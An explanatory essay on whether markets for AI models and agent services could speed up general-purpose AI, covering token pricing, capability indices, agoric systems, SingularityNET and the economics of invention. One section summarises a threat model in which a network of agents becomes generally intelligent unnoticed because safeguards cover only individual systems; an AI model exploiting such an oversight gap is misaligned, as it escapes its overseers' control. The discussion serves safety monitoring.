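# Could a marketplace for AI models and services speed up general-purpose AI?

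## What is traded on a market for AI, and what would faster progress mean?

A marketplace for artificial intelligence (AI) is a website or programming interface through which people, or programs acting for them, obtain AI models or the work of AI models from others. Some researchers argue that general-purpose AI might arrive sooner if many developers, and in time AI systems themselves, traded with one another on such a market than if a few large laboratories worked alone. Here, "general-purpose" means that one system, or several working together, can do many different kinds of task well. The frontier is the highest level of this ability that any system has reached at a given date.

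The basic good on these markets is a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, while developers of closed models keep them and sell only access.

### One request, from a company's program to a model and back

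Suppose an online shop wants a model to draft replies to its customers' emails. The shop has no computers that can run one, so it rents access to a model over the internet. Its program sends each email and some instructions through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. The text it sends is called the prompt, and running a trained model to get an answer is called inference.

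*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of firm behind such a request. Creators train the models. Inference providers run models on large computer clusters and sell the output. Aggregators sell access through one interface to models from many creators, run by many providers. One firm can fill several of these roles. Google, for example, trains models, runs them in its own cloud and sells the output.

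If the shop uses the aggregator OpenRouter, it first buys credits in US dollars, and OpenRouter charges a fee of 5.5% on the purchase, with a minimum of 80 cents. The program then sends its prompt, the name of the model to use, and a key that identifies the account. If several providers run that model, OpenRouter's software selects one. The shop can ask for the cheapest or fastest provider, and can rule out those that store customers' text. If the selected provider returns an error, the software automatically sends the request to the next one.

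The provider's computers divide the prompt into tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of one, and the model generates its reply in tokens too. Providers charge by the token and quote prices per million. Demirer and colleagues distinguish four kinds. Prompt tokens are fairly cheap because the model processes the whole prompt in a single pass. Completion tokens, which make up the reply, cost more because the model generates them one at a time. Reasoning tokens, the intermediate working that some models produce before they answer, are usually the most expensive. Cached tokens are often the cheapest because the provider can store and reuse its computation for repeated text, such as instructions the shop sends with every email. The reply returns to the shop through the aggregator, OpenRouter, which deducts the cost of the tokens from the shop's credits.

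Suppose the provider charges $1 per million prompt tokens and $4 per million completion tokens, and each email uses 2,000 prompt tokens and 500 completion tokens. One reply then costs 0.4 cents. A million replies cost $4,000, and OpenRouter's fee on that much credit is $220. OpenRouter keeps the fee and adds no markup to the provider's price. A customer with its own provider account can also pay the provider directly and use OpenRouter only for routing. On the ordinary plan, OpenRouter then charges nothing on the first $25,000 of usage a month and 5% above that.

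The creator's share of the $4,000 depends on whether the model is closed. The creator of a closed model either acts as the provider or has an agreement with one. Anthropic, for example, sells access to its Claude models on its own platform and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. With an open-weight model, any firm with enough chips can download the weights and sell the output. Demirer and colleagues found more than 20 providers for some open-weight models and, as one would expect, pressure on prices. Unless the licence requires a payment, the model's creator may receive nothing from the shop. *Tokens and pricing*, a price list from the payments company Stripe, accordingly has separate entries for a model's author, who owns it, and its provider, who sets the rate.

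### Five arrangements under one name

The word "marketplace" covers several arrangements, which differ in what is traded. In the simplest, a laboratory sells access to its own model through an API. Because the API has only one seller, it is not a market by itself, though customers can go to another laboratory.

An aggregator offers models from many sellers through one API. The shop can switch models by changing a name in its request, instead of connecting its program to a new API and tracking another set of prices. Demirer and colleagues argue that this easier switching increases competition among providers. Whether the shop buys directly or through an aggregator, it gets the model's answers but not its weights.

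A model repository, such as Hugging Face, distributes the weights themselves. Developers publish models and datasets there, and others download them, usually for free. A downloader can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, or merge its weights with those of a related model. They can then publish the result, called a derivative model, in the repository. Strangers can therefore improve a model, which customers who only receive answers cannot do. These arrangements can overlap. Hugging Face is also something of an aggregator because, according to its *Inference Providers documentation*, it passes requests on to inference providers and charges the providers' own rates with no additional fee.

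A marketplace for finished agents sells a more complete product. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools or other systems. The online shop would buy a customer-service agent instead of writing a program that calls a model. It would pay by the month or by the case, and might never learn which model the agent uses. The seller need not have trained a model, since good instructions, a few tools and rented access to someone else's model may be enough.

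In a network of trading agents, the buyer is a program too. An agent preparing a Spanish catalogue might find another agent that translates better, agree a price, pay, and check the result. Each agent could be quite narrow while the network as a whole handled a wide range of work, so the network itself could be considered a form of general-purpose AI more directly than the other arrangements could. Repositories would have to speed up general-purpose AI through the improvements that people make to shared models. Laboratories' APIs and aggregators would do so mostly through sales that pay for better models.

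### What "acceleration" can mean

The claim that marketplaces speed up AI can mean any of four things, and people easily confuse evidence for one with evidence for another.

In the strong sense, faster progress would mean that the frontier (the best system in existence) reaches a given level of capability earlier than it otherwise would have, say by a year. This is the only sense in which general-purpose AI itself would come sooner.

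Faster progress may mean that other groups of models, such as open-weight ones, catch up with the frontier sooner. A group's lag is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its first appearance in that group. The lag can shrink even if the leaders advance at the same pace as before.

Progress may mean that the same capability gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses a large set of current and past prices for running benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. It finds that the price of a given level of performance in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. It attributes this to economic forces as well as more efficient hardware and algorithms. It also warns that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came from more expensive models, so the best available performance can stay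 expensive even as last year's becomes cheap.

Finally, faster progress may mean that more people use existing AI. In a poll by the research organisation Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, half of Americans said they had used an AI service in the past week (Ipsos, *Half of Americans report using AI services*, 2026), so that share could double even if no model improved.

An aggregator could plausibly lower prices and attract users within weeks. The revenue might then speed up progress at the frontier by paying for chips and researchers, but that claim needs separate evidence. A marketplace might also change who controls AI, meaning who can run a model, alter it or cut others off from it, without changing the pace of progress.

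### How the Epoch Capabilities Index measures the frontier

Distinguishing faster progress at the frontier from a shorter lag behind it requires a scale that can compare models from different years. A single benchmark does not provide one. Once the best models score close to 100%, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them, and developers move to harder tests that the older models never took.

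Epoch AI publishes an index that deals with this problem, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assigns each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. These three numbers give the score that the model should get:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

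When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. In Epoch's example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

A statistical procedure estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the table of known results. Models tested on several of the same benchmarks link the old tests to the new ones. The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The approach comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Google DeepMind funded and helped write, though the index belongs to Epoch alone.

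The scale has no natural zero, so only differences between values are meaningful. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) the value 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) the value 150. When Epoch launched the index, an increase of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" that the research organisation METR measures. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need for it, that the model completes in half of its attempts.

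The frontier currently rises by about 14 to 15 points a year. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the models that set a new record on release, beginning in September 2024 with the first reasoning models (those that work through intermediate steps before answering). The line rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the record-setters among non-reasoning models. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated that the pace rose in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15. Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, still gives 14. Individual scores are consistent with this rate, since GPT-5 scored 150 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored about 162.5, a rise of 12.5 points in ten months.

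Suppose, for simple arithmetic, that a follower is four months behind the frontier. If both improve by 15 points a year, the follower trails by 5 points, so it is at 155 when the frontier is at 160. If a marketplace halved the lag to two months, the follower would rise to 157.5, while the frontier would gain nothing. The follower would gain those 2.5 points only once, because both would then keep improving at 15 points a year. If the marketplace instead raised the frontier's pace from 15 points a year to 18, the best system would be 3 points higher after one year than it would otherwise have been and 6 points higher after two, and the difference would keep growing.

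Effects of this size are hard to see in any single model. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is wider than the gap in the example, so only a trend over many models could show the effect. Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do so more aggressively, in which case the ECI understates how far those models trail. The ECI also rates individual models, so a network of trading agents would need its own benchmark results before anyone could place it on the scale.

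### The comparison that the question needs

If the best AI models improve while marketplaces grow, that is weak evidence that the marketplaces sped up progress, since investment and better chips could produce both. The comparison has to be between progress with the marketplace and progress by large laboratories that train their own models with their own staff, data and tools, and sell outsiders only access to the finished models.

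AI would progress quickly even without a marketplace. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, and that training costs rise by a factor of 3.5 a year. It attributes most of the progress in AI to this growth in scale. To speed up progress, a marketplace has to add more than it takes away. Chips and engineers that serve a marketplace are not available for a laboratory's next training run, and customers who move to a cheap copy stop paying for the original. But a marketplace may also draw in specialists, data and ideas that no laboratory would have hired or bought.

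Nobody can observe what this year would have been like without marketplaces, and AI laboratories already sell through clouds and aggregators, so their progress can't be cleanly separated from the marketplaces' effect. Two narrower comparisons are possible. One is whether a system assembled from several developers' models beats the best single model of the same date for the same money. The other is whether people who build on a shared model reach a level that no laboratory has yet reached, or one that the laboratories passed some months earlier.

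## Why would trade among AI systems lead to general intelligence?

The argument has two versions, both of which appear in the 1988 paper that set out the idea. In one, a market speeds up research by paying people to build better AI and to combine what they have built. In the other, the network of trading systems is itself the general intelligence, much as a city can build and run a hospital although no single inhabitant could. A market could speed up research without the network itself becoming intelligent, so someone can accept one version without accepting the other.

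### Programs that charge one another

Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed in *Markets and Computation* that programs should buy and sell services among themselves. They called such software an agoric system, after the agora, the Greek marketplace. In such a system, the owners of processors and storage charge programs for using them. Each program passes its costs on to whoever it serves and may add a royalty for its author, so the person at the end of the chain pays for everything.

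Prices allocate resources without a central planner, so nobody has to know in advance how much each job gains from each machine. *Markets and Computation* gives an example with two machines and two jobs. One machine is faster and has an extra processor that suits simulations. A simulation of fluid flow badly needs that processor, while a theorem prover would benefit from the faster machine but could do without it. If the theorem prover has the higher priority, an ordinary scheduler gives it the fast machine. In a market, the simulation would offer almost nothing for the slow machine, and the slow machine's price would fall until it was the better deal for the theorem prover.

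Miller and Drexler thought that an agoric system could work without intelligent programs, but that building one might speed up AI. Researchers at the time saw the slow transfer of knowledge from people to programs as a major obstacle, and that knowledge was scattered across society. A market could pay people to supply it, provided customers were charged by use. Suppose someone builds a simple program out of five sophisticated ones. If software sells by the copy, each owner will want a full licence fee, so the new program must cost at least as much as all five together, even for a customer who will use it once. If the owners charge by use instead, that customer pays little and the five owners still earn something.

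Selling answers as a service, rather than selling the knowledge behind them, also protects the seller because it makes the knowledge harder to copy. Miller and Drexler suggested keeping valuable programs on a few secure machines and letting customers reach them over a network, which is essentially how laboratories sell closed models today. They expected the advantage to be temporary, because the knowledge would spread and competition would push the price down towards the cost of the computing.

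They also claimed that the market itself would become intelligent. In *Markets and Computation*, a system's intelligence depends on the range of goals it can achieve, how fast, and how efficiently. The system need not have a will or a consciousness, or any goals of its own. By this measure human society is arguably the most intelligent system known, since no individual could match even what the computer industry does. The whole argument runs roughly as follows:

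1. Much of the knowledge that AI needs is spread across many people. (Testable.)
2. People supply more of it, in a form that others can build on, if they earn money whenever someone uses it. (Testable.)
3. Programs that combine these contributions can do things that none of them can do alone. (Testable.)
4. A market in such programs therefore speeds up AI. (Testable, given a comparison with AI built without one.)
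5. Anything that achieves a wide range of goals quickly and efficiently is intelligent. (A definition, which no experiment can settle.)
6. A large enough market of programs is therefore intelligent. (Testable only for someone who accepts 5.)

The second premise looks weaker than it did in 1988. Developers of large language models got around much of the knowledge problem by training on text that people had already written, and few of those people earn anything when a model answers a question. The premise may still hold for knowledge that nobody has published, such as how a particular factory schedules its repairs.

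Trade also has transaction costs, because two programs must find each other, agree a price, keep accounts and have some reason to trust each other. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase used such costs to explain why firms exist when their employees could in principle trade with one another as freelancers. Miller and Drexler expected small programs to form "firms" too, with simple rules for dividing income internally and trade only with outsiders. On this reasoning, a large AI laboratory is a firm that does internally most of what programs could otherwise trade for, and a market has to outperform it despite the extra transaction costs.

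A market inside a computer can also create monopolies. If one program holds the only copy of a useful table and sets the most profitable price, other programs will buy fewer look-ups than would be worthwhile, or waste memory storing old answers. The programmer can fix this by merging the table with the programs that use it, but that ends the trade between them.

Miller and Drexler admitted that nobody had yet built an agoric system, and that the idea was not suited to formal proof or to small, convincing demonstrations. They attributed this mainly to scale. One programmer, or a few who trusted each other, could still manage the software of the time without prices, and the overhead of accounting would have outweighed its benefits.

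### Can one AI use what another has learned?

In December 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated how suddenly advanced AI would arrive. Yudkowsky expected that a single AI could learn to improve its own design and quickly surpass everyone else. Hanson thought this was possible but unlikely, and expected many AIs to improve together by sharing and selling what they had learned, as firms in an economy do.

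Their disagreement was largely about what makes a mind powerful. Hanson compared a mind to a city. New York has plenty of badly planned streets, but someone who built a better-planned city in the desert would struggle to attract anyone, because New York already has the people and the businesses. In the same way, he thought, a mind depends mostly on its huge stock of facts, habits and methods, which he called content, and only a little on clever overall design. His case has these steps:

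1. Powerful minds owe most of their power to accumulated content. (Testable in part, by comparing designs given the same content.)
2. One project working alone cannot accumulate enough of it. (Testable.)
3. AI designs will converge on common standards, as other technologies have, and the standards will make content easy to share. (Testable, and AI has had time to converge.)
4. Groups that share improvements will therefore outpace those that start from scratch. (Testable.)

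Yudkowsky doubted the third step. He argued that two AIs seeing an apple for the first time would each form their own concept of it and build further ideas on that concept. Their thoughts would then in effect be in different languages, even if both ran the same program, and the problem would be far worse if their designs differed. AI projects of the time seldom used anything that another project's system had learned, because it was easier to collect some raw examples and learn everything again. Improvements to an AI's own code would be equally hard to sell to an AI with different code, so they would benefit only their owner.

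Hanson replied that AI researchers neglected compatibility because they were more interested in writing papers than in building systems people would use. He said commercial software developers tried much harder to match standards and share code. He also considered it a fantasy that feeding raw data into the right mathematical design could produce human-level intelligence.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky was entirely right. Training a large language model looks much like the recipe that Hanson dismissed. But the training data are mostly text written by humans, so the model inherits a vast stock of human content, as Hanson said an AI would have to. Yudkowsky allowed an exception for AIs built to the same design so that they could share, and that exception has become important because developers can now merge the weights of related models. Models with quite different weights can also exchange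 ordinary language and computer code, which AI systems could hardly do in 2008.

His objection applies most strongly to trade in the contents of a mind, and much less to trade in services, which Miller and Drexler had preferred for a different reason. One agent can buy a Spanish translation from another without sharing any internal concepts with it. But the buyer doesn't get better at Spanish, so it will have to pay for the next translation too, unless its developer trains it on the answers it has bought, a technique called distillation. Trade in services can therefore let a network do more kinds of tasks without making any of its members more capable, whereas Hanson's AIs were supposed to improve each other.

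### Goertzel's network of narrow programs

In 2017 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was preparing to launch a business based on this idea with the robot designer David Hanson and the blockchain specialist Simone Giacomelli. The business, SingularityNET, was an online market for AI services. It relied on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that a network of computers keeps without a central owner. According to The Innovator (2017), AI agents would use smart contracts, which are programs that run on the blockchain, to exchange work, agree on its value and pay each other automatically in crypto tokens. Any participant could post a task.

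Goertzel saw AI programs as impressive but narrow. In Verdict AI's *Hanson Robotics Bringing AI Development to the Masses*, he listed one AI that plays Go, one that drives a car and one that checks for credit card fraud, and said someone had to bring them together. In a white paper passage reproduced in a Packt book, SingularityNET aimed to connect such tools "to form a coordinated Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI that can do any task people can routinely do. On its code page, SingularityNET promised that payments would let different AIs join "into a single dynamic intelligence".

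As premises, his argument is:

1. AI programs are narrow, and programs from different makers do not work together. (Testable, and truer in 2017 than it is now.)
2. A common protocol with automatic payment lets them find, hire and pay one another. (Testable.)
3. The prospect of payment attracts more developers, who add more kinds of program. (Testable.)
4. When enough programs work together, a general intelligence emerges that nobody designed. (Testable only if someone names beforehand the tasks that the network should then manage.)

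The argument depends almost entirely on the fourth premise, and the first three give no reason to believe it. A Go program and a fraud detector can pay each other indefinitely without either learning to plan a holiday. Planning one requires a program that can interpret the request, divide it into jobs, and detect results that make no sense, and such a program already needs a good deal of general ability.

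Goertzel conceded something close to this in an interview for Bitcoin Magazine's *Creating a Blockchain-Based Network of Interoperable Artificial Intelligences*. He said that AGI could emerge on the platform from many humans and many programs, some of them already partly general. But he said the network did not remove the need for "fundamental algorithmic work on AGI reasoning and learning and memory", though it would give that work a setting in which it could have a rapid effect. This is a much more modest claim, because someone still has to invent the missing methods, while the market helps spread and pay for them.

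The plans for 2019 show the same division of labour. A white paper by SingularityNET (2019) lists services under development for social robots, including face recognition, gaze tracking and speech recognition. The project's own team also planned to build something more ambitious, a working model of the thoughts, feelings and intentions of the person talking to the robot Sophia. They intended to build it with Goertzel's AGI software, OpenCog, rather than rely on it emerging from trade among the other services.

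### Services that build services

Drexler returned to the subject in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which described what he called comprehensive AI services. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) summarises his argument that AI systems beyond human ability were more likely to come from many services, each limited to its own task, than from one all-purpose agent. The services are comprehensive because they include the development of new services. This gives the proposal a way to speed up AI development that SingularityNET's published aims lacked, since better research tools would help to make the next set of services, including still better research tools.

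1. Developers can build a separate AI service for each task that customers want done. (Testable, one task at a time.)
2. AI services can take over the work of developing further services. (Testable.)
3. Together the services come to cover everything that a single general agent could do. (Testable for any agreed list of tasks.)
4. The world can therefore have general and even superhuman AI without an all-purpose agent. (Follows if the others hold.)

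Laboratories now use AI extensively in their own research, which supports the second premise. But a laboratory can use its own models and keep the improvements to itself, so this is not evidence that research needs a market.

The writer Gwern Branwen and the AI researcher Richard Ngo have both argued that unified agents have advantages over bundles of services. In a bundle, someone has to define each task and pass results from one service to the next. If a person does this, they soon become the slowest part of the system. A unified agent can decide for itself what to find out next, and it can draw on the whole history of the job, including small details that turn out to matter later. Customers will pay for these advantages, so developers have a reason to build unified agents.

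Supporters of services can fairly answer that one of the services may itself be an agent that coordinates the others. But this gives up much of the original contrast between services and agents, because an agent that can run any project by hiring specialists has a good part of the general ability itself.

### Four agents and a financial report

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind assume from the start that the AI systems are agents. Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents with different skills, none of which is an AGI. They consider this a neglected danger because developers test and safeguard individual systems, so a network could become generally intelligent without anyone noticing. They want safeguards in place before that happens and do not recommend building an AGI this way.

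The paper's example is a financial analysis of a company. Agent A, the orchestrator, receives the request and divides it up. It sends agent B to search for market news and the company's official filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from those filings. Agent D, which can run code, calculates trends from C's figures and B's news. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. According to the paper, the group can do financial analysis although none of its members can.

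The example illustrates division of labour, but it is weak evidence for a new kind of intelligence, because A could do the whole job alone with only a search tool, a document reader and permission to run code. The chain might also fail. If B, C and D each get their part right 90% of the time, independently of one another, all three parts are right only 73% of the time, and A has to be good enough at finance to notice the errors in the other 27% of cases.

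Laid out in steps, the hypothesis is:

1. No single agent yet has all the skills that general intelligence requires. (Testable, and the answer can change with every new model.)
2. Agents differ in their skills and tools, and for many jobs a narrow agent is cheaper than the best general one. (Testable.)
3. Common standards let agents find, instruct and pay one another at little cost. (Testable.)
4. A network that sends each job to a suitable agent will then routinely solve tasks that no member could solve alone. (Testable, by running the members and the network on the same tasks.)
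5. If those tasks are varied enough, the network is an AGI. (Depends on how varied is enough.)

The paper proposes the fourth premise as the sign to watch for. It suggests tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can solve, and looking for groups that keep working together and exchange a lot of data. It acknowledges that there may be no clear moment when general intelligence arrives. The change could be gradual, as skills accumulate, or sudden, if someone introduced a much better orchestrator. It might even happen without an orchestrator, if agents could find other agents and buy the skills they lacked.

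People might also do some of the work. Miller and Drexler had already imagined programs that hire humans, and Goertzel counted humans among the parts of his network. Tomašev and colleagues would still call the system patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if people did only narrow or physical tasks while the agents set the goals and coordinated the work. Without a limit like this, the term would cover any company whose staff use AI.

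### Standards, and the price of dealing with strangers

The hypothesis depends heavily on its third premise. Tomašev and colleagues point to two existing standards, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents communicate with each other. They suggest that the spread of such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents. In effect, Hanson's prediction of convergence has come true for the messages these systems exchange, whether or not the models themselves converge internally.

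A standard specifies how agent A sends C a document and what form the reply will take. It does not establish whether C reads documents accurately, or who pays if a wrong figure ends up in the report. A has to check C's work, trust C's reputation or accept the risk. These are all transaction costs, and Tomašev and colleagues expect the network to remain sparse while they are high. They also point out that firms adopting electricity and information technology first spent heavily on reorganising, and that measured productivity dipped before it rose. But if standards bring transaction costs close to zero, the network could grow very quickly.

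Transaction costs also have to fall fast. Suppose a general model does a job for 10 cents and a specialist does it for 4, plus 3 cents to find, pay and check the specialist. Using the specialist saves 3 cents. If prices fall fivefold in a year, the low end of the range in *The Price of Progress*, the general model will do the job for 2 cents and the specialist for 0.8. If the transaction still costs 3 cents, using the specialist will cost 1.8 cents more than using the general model. Tomašev and colleagues expect specialised models to stay slightly cheaper even when the best general ones have become much cheaper. The cost of finding and checking a specialist can easily exceed that small saving, although checking also gets cheaper if another model does it.

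### When one model can do all the jobs

Large general models are the most serious difficulty for every version of the argument. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that use more computing power had repeatedly beaten methods that built in human knowledge of a particular field. Large language models followed the same pattern. One model can now translate, summarise, write programs and answer legal questions, all of which used to require separate systems. Yudkowsky had expected something similar in 2008. He argued that human skills draw on the same underlying machinery, so an AI with human-level skill at biological research could learn many other jobs, just as an economy that can make toasters can also make light bulbs.

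Individual agents have also improved quickly since the patchwork paper. In December 2025, the paper supported its first premise partly by noting that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. In May 2026, METR estimated the limit for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the most its tasks can reliably measure. This does not make the model an AGI, but each such gain reduces what a network of agents could add.

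The agents in a network may also be similar to each other. Tomašev and colleagues say they could all be copies of one base model, and see this as an advantage because copies are less likely to pursue conflicting goals. In that case, the laboratory that trained the base model would have supplied most of the general ability, and the network would have added instructions, tools and a way to divide the work.

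One reply is that Sutton argued against knowledge that people build in by hand, so a specialist that learns from a large amount of data in its own field does not go against his lesson. Another is that specialised systems still drive cars and play better Go than language models do. A network can also work on many parts of a task at once and handle more material than fits in one model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at a time.

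The paper *Position* (2026) presents systems of specialised agents as a foreseeable route to AGI, partly on the basis of the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no learning method can be the best at every conceivable task. This is a weak argument for specialists. Nobody needs an AI for every conceivable task, and the tasks people care about have a lot in common, which is why one model can be good at so many of them. The theorem also applies to a router with a hundred specialists behind it, because that system is itself a learning method.

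Others would use a less demanding definition of general intelligence. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that human intelligence consists mainly of separate and rather brittle areas of expertise, so an "archipelago" of specialised AI experts would also be a general intelligence. Miller and Drexler's definition leads to the same conclusion. Anyone who accepts such a definition may reasonably say that trade can produce general intelligence, but the choice of definition does not make any task possible sooner.

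The best argument for a market is that different organisations own different resources. However capable a model becomes, its developer will not own every hospital's records or every company's simulator. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine research agents from different organisations that pay one another for data, tools and experiments, and robots that pay a nearby robot to do a job for them. Even equally intelligent agents would benefit from such trade, because each has access to something the others lack. This could speed up research, including on AI. But the paper's examples are about gaining access to resources or allocating scarce ones, as when two assistants want the same holiday home and one accepts payment to give way. None of them requires the agents to become more general by trading.

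*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes how many agents, each already an AGI, might combine into a superintelligence, perhaps through auctions and prices and without anyone designing the whole system. On that path, laboratories build AGI first and the market extends it, so trade could speed up the arrival of AGI only by giving the laboratories money or improving their research.

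## When does a market or a common pool speed up invention?

Markets have sometimes sped up invention, and trade in AI would have to do the same if it is to bring general-purpose AI sooner by giving laboratories money or improving their research. Economists have described several ways this can happen, but each stops working beyond some point, and for AI that point may come early.

### Do larger markets draw more research?

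In theory, companies do more research when they expect to sell more. This is hard to prove, because a good invention also creates its own market. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using the ageing of the American population. They worked out which age groups use each category of drug, then calculated how much its potential market had grown or shrunk as the number and incomes of people in those groups changed. The baby boom happened independently of drug research, so if new drugs followed these changes in market size, the changes must have led companies to develop them.

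As the baby boomers aged, fewer new drugs appeared for the young and more for the middle-aged. When the potential market for a category grew by 1%, the number of new non-generic drugs in it rose by about 4%. This is more plausible than it sounds, because Acemoglu and Linn also had data suggesting that a 1% larger potential market went with about 4% more actual spending. New drugs therefore rose roughly in proportion to sales.

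Later estimates are lower. Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014) used sales data from 14 countries in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* and found that a 10% larger market brought about 2.3% more new drugs. On average, it took $2.5 billion of extra revenue to support one more new drug. They suggest that profit margins may fall as more drugs compete, or that companies may already have made the easier discoveries.

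Margins matter because profit, rather than use, pays for research. In Acemoglu and Linn's model, companies keep entering the race for a better drug until another dollar of research returns only a dollar on average. This gives a simple formula for the rate of discovery:

new drugs per year = (discoveries per dollar of research × yearly profit from the best drug) − interest rate

If a discovery costs $100 million on average and the interest rate is 5%, a yearly profit of $20 million attracts enough research for about one discovery every seven years. A profit of $10 million brings one every 20 years. At $5 million or less, nobody does the research. By the same reasoning, the creator of an open-weight model who earns nothing from inference providers could have no reason to train the next one, even if the model has millions of users.

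Two expansions of American public health insurance provide a test of this. Medicare Part D subsidises prescription drugs for elderly and disabled people, and *The Impact of Medicare Part D on Pharmaceutical R&D* found that its passage was associated with more research on the kinds of drugs those patients use. *Which Markets (Don't) Drive Pharmaceutical Innovation?* (Garthwaite, Sachs and Stern, 2021) found no sign of extra research when individual states expanded Medicaid, possibly because Medicaid pays so little for drugs.

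A larger market seems to encourage mainly research that is already close to a product. In *Market Size and Research*, Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021) found that Medicare Part D had no causal effect on biomedical research in the decade after it began, and only limited evidence of a response from company scientists doing applied work. An AI laboratory does much of its basic research and product development together, so its sales may influence earlier stages of research than a drug company's do, but the drug evidence doesn't show this.

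### Specialists and the cost of coordinating them

Adam Smith thought the size of the market limited how far workers could specialise. Becker and Murphy (1994) argued in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* that the cost of coordinating specialists is usually the tighter limit. A large city would have enough patients for each of its many paediatricians to concentrate on a single childhood disease. Few do, because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child. They would have to take the child to several specialists, who would then have to coordinate the treatment. Buyers of narrow AI services have the same difficulty when they don't know what kind of help a job needs.

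In Becker and Murphy's model, a team of n people divides up the tasks that go into one product. Each member gets better as the team grows, because each has fewer tasks to learn, but the team also becomes harder to coordinate. Net output per member is

y = A·H^γ·n^θ − λ·n^β

where H is general knowledge, A is the level of technology, λ is the cost of coordination, and β is larger than θ, so that costs eventually outgrow benefits. If A·H^γ is 10, θ is ½, and λ and β are both 1, the best team has 25 members and the net output per member is 25. It stays at 25 members even if the market contains a million possible partners. If better standards halve the cost of coordination, the best team grows to 100 members and net output per member doubles to 50. A marketplace can therefore help a great deal by making cooperation cheaper, but beyond a certain size it gains nothing from having more participants.

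The model also gives a reason to expect more specialisation over time. As general knowledge grows, each specialist has more to learn, and larger teams become worthwhile. Becker and Murphy point out that probably no more than 15% of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% of American physicians when they wrote.

Physicians specialise largely because they have limited time to learn. A laboratory must also pay to train a model in a second field, but it pays only once and can then copy the result as often as it likes. AI systems therefore have less to gain than people from specialising in one field.

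### Ten services in a chain

Becker and Murphy assumed that a product requires every one of its tasks. The financial analysis divided among several agents was a job of this kind, and such jobs fail more often as the chain of tasks gets longer. If a job passes through ten services, each right 95% of the time and independent of the others, it succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95^10). A single general system that completes the same job 70% of the time is the better choice.

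To match the general system, each of the ten services would only have to be right 96.5% of the time instead of 95%. At 99% each, the chain would succeed 90% of the time, far more often than the general system. Small gains in the reliability of each service can therefore make a useless network useful, but small gains in a general model can also make the network unnecessary.

Checking the work at each step makes the chain more reliable. If a checker catches half of the errors at every step, never rejects good work, and has the service try once more when it finds an error, each step succeeds 97.4% of the time and the whole chain 77%. A general system can also check its own work, so the comparison should allow it the same effort as the chain of services.

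The 60% figure also depends on the services failing independently. If they tend to fail on the same difficult jobs, perhaps because they use the same base model, fewer jobs contain an error and the chain succeeds more than 60% of the time. A second attempt is then also more likely to fail, so the checker helps less.

### A thousand models and half a million pairs

A shared pool of models might speed up invention even without any division of labour, because people can combine what others have already made. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) builds a theory of economic growth on this idea. Weitzman compared invention to an agricultural research station crossing existing plants to get better ones. One of his examples is Thomas Edison's search for a light-bulb filament, in which Edison tried thousands of materials with the rest of his design (retold in the blog post *Taking a stab at some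 psychohistory*). Weitzman's main conclusion was that growth is limited less by the supply of possible new ideas than by the ability to turn them into something usable.

A pool of n models contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 models make 4,950 pairs and 1,000 models make 499,500. A computer that takes an hour to combine and test each pair would need about seven months for the smaller pool and 57 years for the larger one. The larger pool also contains about 166 million possible groups of three. Evaluation soon becomes the scarce input, and each added model lengthens the backlog.

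The extra testing may not help much either. If the quality of the pairs follows a bell curve, the best of 4,950 should be about 3.7 standard deviations above the average and the best of 499,500 about 4.7, so a hundred times as many tests improve the best result by only about one standard deviation. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) showed that recombination can sustain growth even when exceptional results are this rare, if the number of combinations increases fast enough. But combinations must be tested before they are useful, so Weitzman's limit still applies.

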